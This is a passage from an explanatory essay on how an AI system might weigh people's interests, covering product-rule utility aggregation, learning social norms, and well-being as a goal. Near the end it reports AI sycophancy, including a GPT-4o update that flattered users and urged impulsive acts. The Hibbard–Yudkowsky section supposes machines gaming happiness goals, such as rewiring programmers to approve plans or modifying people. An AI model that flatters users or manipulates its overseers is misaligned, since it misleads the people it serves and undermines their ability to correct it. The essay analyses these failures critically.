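A ratio scale for each person doesn't require multiplying people's utilities, either. Fryxell (2019), in *A Theory of Experienced Utility and Utilitarianism*, derives a similar scale from preferences over experiences that last for some time, then uses an extra ethical postulate to justify adding people's utilities.

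### Sharing out good things

Multiplication tends to avoid outcomes that leave someone with very little. Skyrms and Narens imagine that new fruit trees appear in the garden of Eden. One way of sharing the fruit gives Adam 1 and Eve 20, and the other gives them 5 each. The products are 20 and 25, so the second ranks higher. (The paper prints 10 instead of 20, which doesn't affect the ranking.) Addition would rank the first higher, because the sums are 21 and 10.

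This resembles prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, and Matthew Adler and others had proposed multiplication for this reason. But Skyrms and Narens's scales don't allow us to say that one person is worse off than another. If we multiply Adam's numbers by 20, the first option gives both people 20 and the second gives Adam 100 and Eve 5. The second option still has the higher product, 500 to 400, though it now looks like the unequal one. Multiplication still gives priority to gains from a lower level, but only within each person's own scale. Raising Adam from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising him from 10 to 11 increases it by a tenth.

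If we know how happiness depends on money, we can work out which division gives the greatest sum of utilities. Suppose Adam and Eve have to divide $100, and each must get at least $1. Adam's utility from x dollars is x, and Eve's is √x, so her utility rises more slowly the more she has. If Adam gets x dollars, the sum is x + √(100 − x). As long as Eve keeps at least $1, each dollar moved to Adam adds more to his utility than it takes from hers, so the sum is greatest when he gets $99. But if we multiply Eve's utilities by 100, the sum is greatest when she gets $99.

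The product of their utilities, x√(100 − x), is greatest when moving another dollar to Adam would raise his utility by the same proportion as it lowers Eve's. That dollar raises Adam's utility by a proportion of about 1/x and lowers Eve's by about 1/[2(100 − x)], because her utility is the square root of her money. These are equal when x = 2(100 − x), so Adam gets two thirds of the money, or about $66.67, whatever units we use for utility. He gets more than half because doubling his money doubles his utility, while doubling Eve's raises hers by only about 41 per cent.

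The mathematician John Nash used the same kind of product in 1950 to solve bargaining problems. In his solution, people maximise the product of their gains over what they would get if they failed to agree. The utility of failing to agree serves as the zero, so the solution works even with von Neumann and Morgenstern's interval scales. If Adam and Eve would both get nothing without a deal, Nash's solution also gives Adam two thirds of the $100. But if Adam has another offer that would give him a utility of 40, Nash's solution rewards his extra bargaining power. It then maximises (x − 40)√(100 − x), which gives him $80. The product of hedonic values still gives him $66.67, because the offer he turned down doesn't affect how happy he is with the money.

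### Pain

A plain product won't work for people in pain, because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one. Skyrms and Narens multiply the sizes of the pains and put a minus sign in front, so −2 and −3 give −6. This is meaningful in any units, but it reverses the preference for equality. If one option gives Adam −1 and Eve −20, and another gives them −5 each, the results are −20 and −25, so the rule ranks the first option higher even though it leaves Eve in agony. It would even rank −0.001 and −1,000, which give −1, above −2 and −2, which give −4.

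When pains are multiplied, the total depends on proportional changes. A small pain is easy to reduce by 99 per cent, and under this rule that is enough to make up for a huge increase in someone else's. If Adam's pain disappears, the total is 0 however much Eve suffers. Skyrms and Narens remark that this is worth considering for people who favour multiplication as a way of helping the worst off but have not thought about pain.

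They find no sensible rule for groups in which some people feel pleasure and others feel pain. Subtracting total pain from total pleasure gives a ranking that depends on the units. Dividing pleasure by pain gives an outcome a very high score when someone's pain is tiny. They also try dividing pleasure by one plus the pain. Suppose Eve gets 2 and Adam gets −1 in one outcome, while Eve gets 1 and Adam gets 0 in the other. Both outcomes then score 1. If we change Adam's units so that his numbers are 10 times larger, the first outcome scores 2/11 (about 0.18). If his numbers are 10 times smaller, it scores 2/1.1 (about 1.82). The second outcome scores 1 in every case, so the choice of units determines which outcome ranks higher.

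Nebel proves that the search can't succeed if the rule has to be impartial. The argument is short for two people. The pair (1, −1) stands for an outcome that gives Adam 1 and Eve −1.

- Impartiality makes (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally good.
- Doubling Adam's unit can't change this, so (2, −1) and (−2, 1) are equally good.
- Impartiality also makes (2, −1) and (−1, 2) equally good.
- So (−2, 1) and (−1, 2) must be equally good, but both people are better off in the second.

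Giving up impartiality doesn't help much. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel 2023) gives a simpler proof of a theorem by Weymark and Tsui. The theorem is about rules that cover both pleasure and pain, ignore the units used to measure each person's happiness, and prefer whatever is better for everyone. If such a rule is also continuous, it must be a dictatorship, which always follows one person's happiness and ignores everyone else's. Some rules avoid dictatorship by jumping at zero, where pleasure turns to pain. One of Nebel's examples ranks any outcome in which Adam suffers and Eve is pleased above any outcome in which Eve suffers and Adam is pleased, however slight Eve's suffering.

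### Different people

We also can't use the product to judge whether it would be good for more people to exist. Adding a person whose life has a value of 2 doubles the product, and adding one whose life has a value of ½ halves it, but these could be the same life in different units. Skyrms and Narens use this against the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that utilitarians must accept what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. According to this conclusion, for any population with a very high quality of life, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The claim has no meaning on Skyrms and Narens's scales.

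Bykvist and Gustafsson object that this blocks too much. Many people think that the Repugnant Conclusion is false and also that some happy populations would be better than much larger ones with lives barely worth living. Skyrms and Narens can't make the second claim. Nor can they say that a future full of extremely happy people would contain more well-being than one with the same number of different people who are all miserable, at least when we count the people already alive. This would often matter in practice. Nebel cites Parfit's argument that almost all social and economic policies affect which people will exist in the future.

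### Risk

Even for a fixed group of people who will all be happy, we can apply the rule to a gamble in two ways. In the ex post approach, we multiply people's happiness in each possible outcome and then average the products. In the ex ante approach, we work out each person's expected happiness and then multiply those numbers.

Bykvist and Gustafsson show that the ex post approach can go against everyone's interests. For example, Alice and Bob can either take a gamble that gives them both 9 or both 1, with equal chances, or have 6 each for certain. The gamble scores 81 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 41 and the sure thing scores 36, so the rule recommends the gamble, even though it gives each of them an expected happiness of only 5.

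The ex ante approach avoids this, because 5 × 5 = 25 is less than 36. It has a different problem, which Skyrms and Narens illustrate with Adam and Eve. Outcome A gives Adam 1 and Eve 5, and outcome C gives Adam 5 and Eve 1, so each outcome scores 5. A coin toss between A and C gives each person an expected happiness of 3, so it scores 9. The toss therefore ranks above both of its possible results, which violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rational choice. The planner will regret the toss once the coin lands, although someone might defend it as fair because it gives both people a chance.

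Skyrms and Narens present this as a choice between a group that is rational and a group that respects its members' unanimous preferences. Bykvist and Gustafsson show that the ex ante approach can fail to respect even unanimous preferences when one decision follows another. Suppose a system is planning a holiday for Alice and Bob, and a coin toss stands in for the weather.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
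| Beach | Alice 9, Bob 1 | Alice 1, Bob 9 |
| Mountains, then hiking after heads | Alice 4, Bob 6 | Alice 2, Bob 10 |
| Mountains, then skiing after heads | Alice 10, Bob 2 | Alice 2, Bob 10 |

If they go to the mountains and the coin lands heads, the system will choose hiking, because 4 × 6 = 24 is more than skiing's 10 × 2 = 20. The system can foresee this, so it calculates that the mountains give Alice an expected happiness of 3 and Bob 8, for a product of 24. The beach gives them 5 each, for a product of 25, so the system chooses the beach. But going to the mountains and skiing whichever way the coin landed would have given Alice and Bob an expected happiness of 6 each, 1 more than the beach.

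The system could avoid this loss by committing to a whole plan in advance. Going to the mountains and skiing gives each person an expected happiness of 6, so that plan would have the highest score, 36. But the system would have to keep to the plan even after the coin lands heads, when hiking scores higher under the same rule.

Harsanyi proved that if the members of a group rank gambles by expected utility, and the group is rational about gambles and respects unanimous preferences, then the group must add its members' utilities, perhaps with different weights. Skyrms and Narens concede that anyone who insists on both requirements for the group would have to go back to sums, and to the problem of choosing the units. *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* is more optimistic, defending Harsanyi's view that a broadly utilitarian theory must hold even if nobody can compare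 people's well-being.

### What an AI system could decide

An AI system could use the product to choose how a fixed group of people will spend time that they will all enjoy. It could pick an outing or divide a windfall, given accurate predictions of what would happen and how happy each option would make everyone. Nobody would have to compare Adam's feelings with Eve's, and neither of them could get a better result by claiming to feel everything more strongly. But the system would need the correct zero for each person, since an error there can reverse the result, as it did when we subtracted 3 from Peter's numbers.

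It would also have to decide how much time to count. While Eve is washing up, she may be in mild discomfort and Adam may be enjoying himself, so the rule doesn't determine which of them should do it. Over the whole evening both may be happy on balance, and then the rule applies. Suppose the evening would be worth 10 to Eve and 8 to Adam without the dishes, and washing up lowers that value by 2 of their own units for whoever does it. The product is 8 × 8 = 64 if Eve does it and 10 × 6 = 60 if Adam does, so Eve should. But if we count the whole week, and it would be worth 40 to Eve and 50 to Adam, the products are 38 × 50 = 1,900 and 40 × 48 = 1,920, so Adam should.

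This happens because each person's happiness adds up over time while the rule multiplies it across people. Nebel proves that, without comparisons between people, a rule must be a dictatorship if it ranks what is better for everyone higher and the group's value under it adds up over time. Counting whole lives would give the system one answer, but deciding who does the dishes would then require predicting the rest of Adam's and Eve's lives.

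The system could not decide whether to relieve one patient's pain if doing so took some pleasure from others and the patient would be in pain on balance either way. If two patients were both in pain, it might leave one in agony to make the other almost comfortable. It could not decide between options when the choice changed who would be born. When outcomes were uncertain, its designers would have to choose between the ex ante and ex post approaches. Browning and Veit call these limits "big bullets to bite" and expect many readers to think that Narens and Skyrms dismiss them too easily. They add, however, that the aim was a workable method and that any such method involves compromises. Bykvist and Gustafsson think the limits also make the theory a poor explanation of what makes outcomes better. A system that had to choose between one person's pleasure and another's pain would still need a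 rate of exchange between them.

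## Having AI systems learn social norms and conventions

In a lunch queue, whoever came first is served first, even if someone further back is much hungrier. Norms like this one settle many conflicts that would otherwise require a rate of exchange between people's utilities. Newcomers can also be right or wrong about these norms, and those who push in will find out that they were wrong. So an AI system could try to learn a society's norms instead of its members' utility functions. Most norms already exist when the learner arrives, unlike the rate that Adam and Eve had to reach by moving towards each other.

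### How a system could learn norms

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines conventions more loosely than Lewis did, as behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. In this theory, a norm exists when strangers throughout a large group approve or disapprove of the same behaviour by convention. An AI system learning norms therefore has to watch how people react to one another. It needs examples as well as rulebooks because people can't state some norms as rules, such as how close to stand to someone during a conversation.

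Suppose an AI assistant handles Eve's phone calls at work. It first observes what people do in each setting and how others react. In meetings, people let their phones ring, and if someone answers, the others frown. At their desks, people answer and nobody minds. The assistant infers that Eve's colleagues expect her not to take calls in meetings. Without the frowns, it couldn't tell whether people were following an expectation or just doing what they wanted. Nobody in the office juggles, for example, but that may only be because nobody wants to. The assistant then follows the expectation by holding Eve's calls until the meeting ends, and otherwise does what she asks.

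A system that maximised total utility would treat her colleagues' frowns as annoyance to weigh against the caller's wish to speak to her, and would put the call through if the caller's gain was larger. The norm learner doesn't need to make this comparison. Norms rule out some actions and leave many others open, so there is usually no single best action for it to find. Demski's *Learning Normativity* distinguishes the two kinds of learning on similar grounds. He sees norms as the result of a complex negotiation between people, which need not maximise any set of values.

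Comparisons between people still affect the outcome, because people make them when they apply norms. Eve's colleagues would forgive her for taking a call from a hospital but not from a salesman. The assistant has to learn which calls they would forgive, but it doesn't need to know whether their comparison is true.

An AI system also has to learn which responses are acceptable when someone breaks a norm. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls the rules for these responses metanorms and notes that they vary substantially across societies. A manager can tell someone to put a phone away, but an AI assistant that did the same might annoy everyone. In *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, Coggins and Steinert (2023) give the example of a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word. They consider this paternalistic because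 it forces a norm on users who never chose it.

What people say about norms can mislead a learner too. Suppose half of Eve's colleagues rank suits first for work, smart casual clothes second and shorts third, and the other half rank them in reverse. If people mention only their first choice, the assistant will hear about suits and shorts but not about smart casual clothes, which are the compromise. Leibo and colleagues use a similar argument to explain how people who learn their preferences from conversation can become polarised.

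### Three versions of the proposal

In January 2019, the online series that includes *What is ambitious value learning?* discussed norm inference, a proposal to separate learning what to do from learning what not to do. Ordinary AI research would make progress on what to do, while a catastrophe would come from a system that didn't know what not to do. For example, if Eve's carpet is clean, a system could infer that nobody should cross it in muddy shoes. People would stay in charge and use such systems as tools, and could work out their deeper values later. The main reason for optimism was that people learn their society's norms well, even though they struggle to say what they value. But it wasn't clear how to express norm following as an optimisation problem, which made it hard to combine with existing training methods.

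Language models have made part of this task easier. Leibo and colleagues recall a 2016 example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone for its owner. Researchers thought it would be hard to write a reward function that covered all such common sense. A language model can already identify the phone as something a person probably owns, and it can be told to behave as a human janitor would. This is good evidence that a system can learn many norms, but weaker evidence that it will follow them, especially if its developers later train it by trial and error to complete tasks, since it may then learn to ignore what a janitor would do.

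Leibo and colleagues propose that AI systems should behave appropriately, which means doing what suits the setting and the role. A system that helps write comedy may swear, but one that helps teach kindergarten may not. They reject the idea that all members of a society share a hidden objective. In their view, people with incompatible values can live together because norms, courts and legislatures resolve their conflicts. They want communities to adapt AI systems for themselves because they think a single standard for every setting would satisfy nobody.

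Leibo and colleagues also doubt that one person's values fit on a single scale. In their model, a person makes decisions much as a language model continues a text, by recalling relevant memories and completing the pattern. Suppose Adam belongs to a group that forbids alcohol and to a club that prefers smoky whisky. The group disapproves of every brand equally, so its disapproval can't be compared with the club's enthusiasm for one brand over another. Adam follows the group in some settings and the club in others. If Leibo and colleagues are right, the problem of comparing Adam with Eve already arises within Adam, and Narens and Skyrms can't assume that he has a utility function. But a utility function can take account of the setting, as it did with the bachelorette party. So the example suggests that a single scale may describe Adam poorly, but it doesn't show that he can't have one.

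In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) want to drop the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people would end up with the same ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still have a consistent geometry. They propose four principles for AI systems: fit each system to its context, let communities customise it, keep adapting it, and divide authority over it among several bodies.

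In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) share the doubts about utility functions but don't propose aligning AI with existing customs. They would align each system with standards appropriate to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A system with a narrow job would follow the criteria for that job, and a general-purpose assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. They think learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against one another. They also criticise current training methods for treating judgements about a particular norm as overall preferences. For example, someone may pick the more polite of two replies without thinking it is better overall.

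To see how the three versions differ, suppose an AI system writes references for departing employees at a firm where everyone exaggerates in them. A system that used norm inference would learn what to leave out, such as an employee's illness, and would otherwise write what the manager asked for. A system that aimed at appropriateness would probably exaggerate as much as people at the firm expect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would ask what the firm, the employee and the next employer could all accept from a writer of references. The answer might be honesty, even though nobody at the firm practises it. People may have to negotiate such a standard before it exists, so it is more like Adam and Eve's agreed rate than a custom a system could observe.

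### Experiments with artificial agents

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied how a group learns to enforce and obey norms. Eight agents at a time gathered berries in a simulated world. Each agent was a neural network that learned by trial and error and started with no concept of a norm or a punishment. A berry was worth 4 points, but berries of one colour were poisonous. A hundred time steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, each further berry it ate was worth only 1 point.

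Agents could also fire a beam at one another, in which case the attacker lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some groups, an agent that ate a forbidden berry appeared in a different colour to the others. Any agent that then hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The group still lost 20 points overall, because the target lost 35.

Agents in groups without a rule never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because its harm came too long after they ate it. When the experimenters made the berry taboo, the agents learned to avoid it, and their total score rose despite the points lost to punishment. Groups in which a harmless berry was also taboo did better still for part of the training. Their advantage was statistically significant in three of ten training periods, or in two after correcting for the number of comparisons.

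Köster and colleagues explain this by the difference between enforcing a rule and obeying it. Agents have to learn to avoid each kind of berry separately, but chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence. The pointless rule gave them more practice at enforcement, and better enforcement taught everyone to avoid the poison sooner. Among the 15 groups with only the useful rule, those that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). Among the 15 groups with both rules, the correlation was only −0.39, which could be due to chance.

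A system that learned norms from these punishments alone couldn't have told the useful rule from the pointless one. This gives designers a reason to be careful about removing norms that look arbitrary. But the experiment doesn't show that groups tend to find useful norms, because the experimenters chose the rules and rewarded agents for enforcing them. The agents also learned to enforce the pointless rule.

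Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, let the agents settle on a convention themselves. They repeatedly paired 24 copies of a language model at random. Each copy picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if its partner picked the same letter and losing 50 if not. It had a record of its last five interactions but no information that it belonged to a larger group. This is Lewis's matching game with more options. With three of the four models tested, the whole population had settled on one letter by round 15, while Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 copies also reached agreement.

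Some letters won more often than others, even when individual copies showed no initial preference. When the only letters were Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first interaction, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third, they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time. The difference came partly from how they responded to failure. After failing with M and then Q, a copy went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Copies almost always kept a letter that had just worked, so M's small advantage grew as more of them agreed on it. Testing single copies before any interaction would have missed this bias.

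Ashery and colleagues also took populations that had already agreed on a letter and introduced copies that always used the other one. The share of such copies needed to make everyone switch depended on the model and on which letter the population had started with. With Llama 3, a single copy in a population of 48, or about 2 per cent, could be enough. With Llama 2, it could take 67 per cent. An earlier experiment with people had found a threshold of 25 per cent.

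All four models are now old, and nobody is worse off if the convention is Q rather than M. The restaurant game, in which someone has to give way, would better match most disputes about norms. The bias still matters for norm learning, because an AI system that learns by watching others will often be watching other AI systems, and could pick up conventions that started as a model's quirks rather than as people's choices.

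### Unjust and unpopular norms

A system that learned norms in a racially segregated town would learn to segregate. Coggins and Steinert object that research on social robots often treats following norms as good behaviour, even though many norms are unjust or favour one group's customs. For example, a robot receptionist in western Europe might learn to ask visitors to uncover their faces, which would offend some Muslim women. Leibo and colleagues accept that appropriate behaviour can be unfair. They cite research showing that women are asked to do thankless tasks at work more often than men, and agree more often. An assistant that learned from this pattern might keep asking women to take the minutes.

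People may also follow a norm that most of them privately dislike, because each believes the others support it. In one study that Coggins and Steinert describe, many college students thought they were unusual in disliking heavy drinking, although many of their peers disliked it too. In another, from the 1970s, white Americans overestimated how many other white people supported strict segregation. An AI system that observed such a group would learn the norm, and by following it would give people one more reason to think everyone else approved.

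Leibo and colleagues reply that a system has no neutral standpoint from which to sort appropriate behaviour into good and bad. They rely on a society's ways of resolving conflict to change its norms, and want people who lose a decision to stay involved. In their 2025 paper, they add that societies can still condemn extreme acts such as war crimes, and can defend these limits as practical protections for people who disagree. But this reply depends on who can take part, since women without the vote couldn't use it to change the norms that kept them from voting.

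Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that a custom has no authority over an AI system unless the people affected would agree to it. The outcome still depends on how those people negotiate. Coggins and Steinert warn that experts may choose norms they think are good for other people, and that a vote of 51 to 49 would produce a system that almost half the group finds inappropriate. They recommend including marginalised people and asking participants whether they endorse a norm or only think others expect it. Asking this would help reveal norms that survive because people misjudge one another's views. But it also requires learning what people privately want, so a system that had to distinguish good norms from merely common ones would still need some value learning.

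### Situations without a norm

Existing norms may give little guidance when something new appears. Coggins and Steinert imagine a robot with a good nurse's bedside manner that can't give medicine or deal with an emergency. It can copy how nurses speak to patients, but patients and nurses would have to develop new norms about what to ask of it and when to leave a patient alone with it. Written rules have gaps too. A robot that had learned never to enter a home uninvited might wait outside during a fire while someone inside needed help.

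A norm that works among people can also fail when an AI system is much more capable than a person. We encourage one another to say interesting things, which is harmless because nobody is so interesting that others can't stop listening. An AI system could be so much more interesting than any person that its users couldn't stop listening to it.

Supporters of norm inference can reply that it was never meant to cover everything. People would remain in charge and could make norms as technology changed, though the system would have to learn the new norms as quickly as the world changed. Leibo and colleagues can reply that completing a pattern doesn't require an exact precedent. A language model that has never encountered a situation can still work out what someone in its role would do in a similar one.

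An AI system that learns conventions will always produce some answer, but if people have no expectation yet, the answer has nothing to match. Its guess could then become the norm, since Leibo and colleagues define a convention as something people reproduce simply because it has a precedent. If one company's model served millions of people, its guess would set a precedent for all of them at once. Under Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' ideal of a good assistant, the system can also consider what its users would accept from an assistant. When it can't tell, it would do better to ask them than to guess.

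### Norms that people are changing

Norms can also change quickly. Many people in Europe gave up shaking hands within weeks at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. A system that sees someone break a norm can't immediately tell an offence from the beginning of a change. In Coggins and Steinert's example, someone who dressed like Steve Jobs in an office twenty years earlier would have seemed to misunderstand what people expected, but would later have turned out to be ahead of everyone else. A system will help preserve the old norm if it updates too slowly, and copy behaviour that people still find rude if it updates too quickly.

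Leibo and colleagues respond by making continual adaptation one of their principles. They also expect communities to try out different norms side by side, so that others can adopt the ones that work. Coggins and Steinert suggest continuing to train systems on sources that reflect current norms. Both remedies require the system to see what people do now, which becomes harder when AI systems produce much of the behaviour it observes.

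Suppose an office has 20 people and 10 AI assistants, who all send the same number of emails and begin each one with "Dear". The assistants will keep this greeting as long as at least half of all emails use it. If 15 people drop it, the other 5 people and the 10 assistants still send half the emails, so the assistants will keep using it until a sixteenth person drops it. If the assistants counted only emails from people, they would stop once 11 people had dropped it, but they couldn't count these reliably once people started asking the assistants to draft their emails.

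## Making well-being the goal of an AI system

People who disagree about how to begin an email, or about religion and politics, mostly still want good lives for themselves and the people they love. An AI system might therefore aim at people's well-being instead of following their norms. This would give it some guidance in situations that have no norm yet, and a reason to reject customs like segregation that make many lives worse. But people can still disagree about what a good life is.

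### Three accounts of well-being

On one account, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good from moment to moment, as the duration-based measure assumes. On another, it goes well to the extent that the person has life satisfaction, meaning that they judge their life as a whole to be going well by whatever standards they choose. A third account lists goods, such as health and friendship, that make a life better even for someone who doesn't care about them.

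Suppose Adam asks an AI system how he should spend his evenings over the next year. Computer games would be fun every time. Writing a novel would frustrate him most evenings, but he would look back on the year with pride. A running club would make him healthier and bring him several friends, though he doesn't enjoy running and wouldn't consider either much of an achievement. If the system goes by momentary feeling, it will recommend the games. If it goes by life satisfaction, it will recommend the novel, and if it uses a list of health and friendship, it will recommend the club. Even a perfect prediction of how each option would turn out wouldn't determine which one to recommend. Adding achievement to the list would leave open how much achievement makes up for worse health.

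*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives several cases in which momentary feeling is a poor guide. A woman in labour may be in great pain and extremely happy, and a smoker may enjoy a cigarette while despising the habit. The paper defines well-being broadly, as how far an interaction with an AI system supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer term, without committing to any one theory. This definition probably counts against the games. But the outcomes the paper lists include less regret, progress towards goals and better relationships. The novel would do better on regret and progress, and the running club on relationships, so Adam's system would still have to choose.

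### Hibbard's proposal

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, proposed that intelligent machines should value human happiness. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that people's happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and their unhappiness would discourage it.

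In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, Hibbard explains why he preferred to give machines the goal of well-being rather than a set of laws. Laws are always ambiguous in places, so they need judges. Machines couldn't safely judge their own cases, and people couldn't keep up with the cases of machines far more intelligent than themselves. He also thought people were the best judges of their own interests, as democracies assume.

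Hibbard wanted the machines to simulate the future and balance immediate pleasure against long-term happiness, which is more careful than maximising smiles. He also warned against using average happiness as the goal. If three people's happiness is 8, 8 and 2, the average is 6, and killing the third person would raise it to 8. He thought a machine should instead be like a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it. In his slides, *What is This Thing Called Love?*, he adds that machines should leave us alone when we want them to. But a mother has to compare her children to decide which one needs her most, and Hibbard doesn't explain how a machine would compare people. He expected it to learn how to balance their interests from well-meaning human teachers.

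### Would a machine learn happiness or its signs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, objects in *Magical Categories* that examples of happy people don't determine what a machine will learn. He tells a story, which he says may not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. It classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

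In the same way, a machine might train on pictures of smiling people, frowning people, cats and boats. Both "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" would fit all its examples. The difference wouldn't matter until the machine became powerful enough to make molecular smiley faces, which none of the pictures had shown, and it might then fill the galaxy with them.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that this machine would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy yet unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. In an email, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he also complained that Yudkowsky had attacked an idea that Hibbard had since revised. In a 2004 version, the machine keeps learning what happiness looks like, and the people it currently recognises correct it by agreeing or disagreeing.

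Yudkowsky answered that a machine can distinguish two things and still put them in the same category. Someone sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though they know she is only paint. He thought the 2004 version would fail in a similar way, because the machine could mass-produce things that resembled people saying "Yes, that's happiness!" Even a machine that identified human smiles correctly could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

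Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, sides with Hibbard and proposes that the machine check its plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky had considered this and suggested that a machine might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why it wouldn't check with them before doing that. He thinks Yudkowsky tacitly assumed that the machine puts efficiency above everything else, when designers could rank it lower.

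Hibbard was right that a capable system could tell a smiley from a happy person, since language models can now explain the difference. But a system can know what happiness is without having learned to aim at it. If people label examples of happiness, the system will get the best score by matching their labels, even where they mistook something else for happiness. Loosemore's check might prevent the worst results, but safety would then depend on the check rather than on the goal of happiness.

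By 2008, Hibbard wanted machines to value people's "long-term life satisfaction". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) concedes that a machine with this goal would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He adds that this problem makes the argument about smiley faces moot.

### Whether people want more than happiness

Yudkowsky also doubts that happiness would be the right goal for a machine that understood it perfectly. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he recalls a futurist's prediction that pills would replace scientific discovery by giving people the same joy without the work. Yudkowsky said he would never take one, because he values both the discovery and the joy. He also wouldn't value a beautiful picture that nobody ever saw. A system that aimed only at good feelings would give people the pills, and one that aimed at life satisfaction might too,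 if the pills also made people believe they had discovered something.

Someone could reply that Yudkowsky wants real discoveries only because they make him happy. He answers that an action's effect need not be the only reason for doing it. People usually feel happier when they get what they want, but showing that happiness is all they want would require showing that nothing else ever matters to them.

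The pill example shows only what Yudkowsky wants. One commenter on his post said they might take the pill in some circumstances. To serve both of them, a system would have to offer the pill to the commenter but not to Yudkowsky. A system whose only goal was happiness would have no reason to treat them differently.

### What a score out of ten measures

A system that aims at well-being also has to find out how people are doing. Researchers often ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Suppose Adam and Eve both answer 6, and then a new bus route improves their lives equally. Adam now answers 8, but Eve, who saves 9 and 10 for events like the birth of a child, answers 7. A system that assumed a point meant the same for both of them would conclude that Adam had gained twice as much. By adding up their answers, it would weigh his well-being against hers at a rate that neither had agreed to.

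People's answers also change as they get used to things. Anderson and colleagues cite research showing that people habituate, so short-term gains in well-being may not last. The same could happen with losses. Suppose Eve injures her knee, and her answer drops from 7 to 4 but returns to 7 two years later. She may feel as good as she did before the injury, or she may have lowered her idea of what deserves a 7. Her answers would be the same either way, but if she has only lowered her standards, she is still worse off and would benefit from treatment. A list of goods that included health would count the injury in both cases.

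The points on one person's scale may also be unevenly spaced. Wodak (2018), in *What If Well-Being Measurements Are Non-Linear?*, compares well-being with loudness. The loudest sound we can tolerate has about 10 million times the pressure of the faintest one we can hear. When people without training rate loudness, they use a roughly logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the pressure instead of adding to it. The range from slight discomfort to agony is also vast, so people may compress it in the same way. Wodak notes that researchers commonly add and average well-being scores as if the scales were evenly spaced, but rarely test whether they are.

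He illustrates the problem with a curve on which reported scores of 10, 50 and 90 stand for actual levels of 5, 65 and 83.75. If two groups both report 50, their actual levels add up to 130. If one reports 10 and the other 90, the reported total is the same but the actual total is 88.75. The curve is an example, but if real reports followed a similar one, average scores could hide serious harm. Suppose a chatbot moved half its users' reported scores from 50 to 10 and the other half's from 50 to 90. The average reported score would stay at 50, while the actual average fell from 65 to about 44.

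If each point stood for a doubling of happiness, adding up scores would amount to multiplying happiness. Scores of 6 and 2 would stand for happiness levels of 64 and 4, and scores of 4 and 4 would stand for levels of 16 and 16. Both pairs of scores add up to 8 and both pairs of levels multiply to 256, but the first pair of levels adds up to 68 and the second to 32. A designer who maximised the sum of the scores in order to maximise total happiness would be using Skyrms and Narens's product rule without realising it.

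Randomised trials avoid some of these problems. Randomly assigned groups should have a similar mix of generous and cautious scorers, so a difference between their averages probably doesn't come from how people use the scale. This reasoning fails if the treatment itself changes how people use it. For example, months of conversation with a chatbot might give someone a new idea of what a 10 would be like.

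### Training on approval

It is much easier to find out whether people like a reply than whether it improved their lives. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

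OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy before it released the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The user data that misled it measured approval, through ratings, comparisons and how people used the model, but didn't measure whether the conversations had helped anyone.

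Other models have the same tendency. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 of them and found that they affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments, 1,604 participants rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. But those replies also made them less inclined to act for other people's benefit. The experiments measured approval and intentions, so they don't show whether anyone's relationships got worse.

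### Asking people later

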